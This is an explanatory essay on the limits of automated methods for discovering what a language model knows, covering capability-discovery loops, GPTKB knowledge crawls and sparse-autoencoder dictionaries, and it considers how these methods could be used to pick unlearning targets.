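In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". In each round, the scientist sees some of the tasks found so far, proposes a new kind of task and writes a way to score it. If the new task is different enough from earlier ones, the subject attempts it and the system records whether the subject consistently succeeds or fails.

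With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about ten cents each. The tasks included puzzles, programming, legal interpretation and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in sequence. People judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scores. They agreed less on tasks they rated very difficult, which may be where a dangerous capability would appear.

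The list was far from complete. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of proposals were still new, not much below the average of 27% for the whole run. When the researchers made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 new tasks, including some unlike anything GPT-4o had proposed. In one, the subject had to invent a language for an underwater species that communicates by echolocation. Repeated runs ended with similar collections of tasks, but this seems to reflect what the scientist model tends to propose as much as what the subject can do, so it doesn't show that the method had found most of the subject's abilities.

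Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models and using the method to supplement existing safety tests. The two scientist models they used are now old, and newer ones would probably find more. The experiments covered only text tasks with a single prompt and answer, so they wouldn't have shown what a model can do as an agent over many steps.

### Listing the facts a model can state

The GPTKB project tries to write down a model's factual knowledge. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary tests can reveal only the knowledge their writers thought to ask about. They started with one name, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked GPT-4o-mini to give as many short statements about him as it could. Each person, place or organisation in the answers became the subject of another question. After ten rounds, which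 took 27 hours and cost $3,500, they had 101 million statements about 2.9 million subjects.

The crawl found material that existing lists lacked. About 63% of the subjects weren't in Wikidata, a large public database, and the statements covered matters such as people's hobbies that Wikidata doesn't record. But some of the subjects were invented. In a sample of statements checked against web search results, 31% were supported, 61% were plausible but unconfirmed, and 8% were implausible or false. The list therefore shows what the model outputs, which isn't the same as the knowledge it contains.

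The list also leaves out simple consequences of what it contains. Of its 318,000 statements about who is married to whom, only 8,000 had a matching statement in the other direction. The researchers say that a list produced this way gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. Later versions don't remove that limit. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) has 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million subjects and does more to separate things that share a name.

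*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested how repeatable these crawls are by limiting them to small subjects, including ancient Babylon and the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Ten identical crawls about Babylon with GPT-4.1-mini all finished, averaging about 1,670 names each. The totals were similar, but on average the names that two crawls shared made up only a third of their combined list. Counting close matches in meaning, about 58% of the names in one crawl had a counterpart in another.

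Obscure names varied the most between crawls. The exact overlap was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of names and 0.22 for names missing from Wikidata. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, had entries in only two of the ten crawls. Even if the model could have answered a direct question about a name, a crawl can miss it because it never reached the person or place that would have led to that name.

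Giordano and Razniewski get a more stable list by keeping only statements that appear in at least three of the ten crawls. This makes sense for describing a model's core knowledge, but it would drop the Celestial Bull. A team looking for unlisted hazards might care most about items that appear in only one or two crawls, which are also harder to tell apart from things the model made up. A crawl of everything a model knows has no natural stopping point, and the large ones ended only when the researchers stopped them.

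None of these projects was built to choose targets for unlearning. Even the 2026 benchmark by Jha and colleagues, which is about choosing what to forget, starts with named songs and books and doesn't look for any the rights holder forgot to mention.

### What a dictionary of features can miss

An autoencoder avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the answers a model gives when prompted. But its dictionary of features can also be incomplete.

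A concept may have no feature at all. This is hard to measure in a real model, where nobody has a full list of the concepts to compare with. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activity from 3,200 known directions:

```
x = b1·c1·f1 + b2·c2·f2 + ... + b3200·c3200·f3200
```

Each f is the direction for one artificial concept. Its b is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and its c sets how strongly the concept appears. Each x is a list of 100 numbers containing about 20 concepts on average. As in real text, some concepts are far more common than others. The most common could appear about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 300,000.

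The researchers trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data and gave them the correct number of features and the correct average number of active concepts. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to common concepts. An autoencoder reduces its average error more by learning a concept that appears often than one that rarely appears.

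This is a bad sign for finding hazards, since specialist knowledge is probably rare in the general text used to train autoencoders. Still, the artificial concepts had random, unrelated directions, and a real model's concepts may be easier or harder to recover. The kind of autoencoder also matters greatly. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK recovered only three out of 3,200.

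Even a concept that the autoencoder has learned may not appear in the dictionary as one clear entry. In feature splitting, several narrow features each cover part of a concept, so "wizards" might become separate features for wizards at school, wizards in battle and wizards' names. In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A "wizards" feature might fire on every wizard except Dumbledore, because a "Dumbledore" feature fires there instead. Someone who read only the label "wizards" wouldn't know about the exception.

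Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that training on more data doesn't reliably prevent absorption. They trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often scored better on absorption.

Some concepts can't be isolated however many features the dictionary has. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the standard kind of autoencoder, in which each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary. Requiring several features to fire together selects a region with no holes or dents. If the examples of one concept form a ring around the examples of another, any such region that includes the whole ring also includes the middle, even if the features are split further. A feature can also fire on a group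 of texts that people have no single name for, so a short label will misdescribe it.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

A complete inventory of concepts should be much the same each time someone makes it. Ghosh and colleagues compared their smaller training runs on a Gemma model with the run on 500 million tokens. For each feature, they found the best counterpart in the larger run's dictionary twice, first by what makes the feature fire and then by what it adds to the reconstructed activity. The table shows how often both comparisons chose the same counterpart, and how often that counterpart also had a similarity above 0.7 on both.

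| Kind of autoencoder | Training tokens | Same counterpart | Close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Even when the autoencoders were trained on 50 million tokens, more than half of their features had no close match, although they reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as autoencoders trained on ten times as much data. Features that match less closely can respond to unrelated topics. In one pair with middling similarity, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics, especially cancer, and its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

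This experiment varied the amount of data, so it doesn't show how much dictionaries differ by chance alone. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. They also cite a more reassuring 2026 study, which found that the features that change from run to run carry little information and fall into groups that do recur. If that is right, two dictionaries capture much the same information but divide it into features differently. This would matter little for reconstructing the activity, but it could matter to someone reading through a list of labels, because a concept with its own entry in one dictionary might be spread over several vague entries in another.

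Autoencoders also leave part of the model's activity unexplained. In Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison on real language models, the fully trained autoencoders explained about 85% of the variation. Nobody can tell from that figure whether the other 15% is just noise or includes rare concepts that have no feature.

Explaining 85% doesn't prove that the dictionary is good either. The researchers also trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values, and these still explained 79%. They scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well descriptions fit the features, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Each direction could still move by up to 37 degrees, so some real learning was possible. But if these restricted dictionaries can score nearly as well, good scores on these tests can't show that a dictionary contains every important concept.

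### Why finding a concept doesn't show that it is dangerous

Even if a search produced a complete list of concepts, someone would still have to decide which ones were hazardous, and a concept's name often isn't enough to tell.

An automated search might find concepts that nobody listed, but reviewers need a threat model, a description of how someone could cause harm, to judge which ones are dangerous. Suppose a publisher wants to remove the solution to a detective novel from a model, and a search turns up "keys to the library", "the gardener's alibi" and "train timetables". Only someone who knows how the murder was done can say which of these gives away the ending. Similarly, a reviewer without a threat model can judge only whether a concept sounds alarming, and would flag harmless history and safety advice while missing dull technical details that matter.

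The size of the lists makes this harder. At ten seconds per statement, one person would need about 140 working years to read the first GPTKB list. A language model could read it much faster, but it would need a description of what counts as dangerous, and that description would leave out any dangers its writers had overlooked.

Reviewing items one at a time would also miss danger that comes from combining harmless pieces of knowledge. The GPTKB list has 2.9 million subjects, which make about 4.2 trillion pairs, and a dangerous combination may involve more than two subjects.

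Discovery could still help experts with this judgement. People are usually better at recognising something they overlooked than at thinking of it unprompted, so a list of unfamiliar concepts might lead them to revise a threat model. Experts would treat the search results as questions to investigate and choose the targets themselves.

### Hiding a known item from the search

Optimists can point out that these methods have already found things missing from existing lists, such as the refusals that Perplexity's own test failed to detect. The methods also need few enough resources to run repeatedly, and people can check each suggestion before acting on it. Even a partial search is worthwhile because it might find one serious hazard that the experts missed.

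Sceptics can reply that the searches do worst on rare and obscure items, where an overlooked hazard is most likely to be. A long list might also give a safety team false confidence that it had covered everything. And if the search finds nothing new, the team can't tell whether nothing was there or the method missed it.

A fair way to test these claims is to hide a known item from the searchers and see whether they find it. For example, an organiser could confirm that a model knows about Luna Lovegood, leave her off the list of characters, and ask a team to identify the missing character. Repeating this with characters ranging from famous to obscure would show how quickly the method's success rate falls as the target becomes less well known.

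Two of the studies above come close to this. Rager and colleagues' crawler recovered 83% of a list it wasn't given, while most of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders recovered less than a tenth of the directions hidden in artificial data. The results differ so much partly because the tasks were different. Tulu 3's developers had trained it specifically to refuse the topics on the list, and simply asking the model found 77% of them, so most weren't well hidden. The artificial data included many concepts that rarely appeared. Rager and colleagues also cite a 2025 project by Marks and others that tested how well several techniques could discover a model's hidden characteristics.

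Neither the crawler test nor the artificial data shows whether a search can recover an unlisted piece of factual knowledge from a real language model, which a team choosing unlearning targets would need to know. Even a good result on a test of that ability would need to be read with caution, because an organiser can hide only items that somebody already knows about. Hazards that no expert has thought of may be harder to find than the hidden items.
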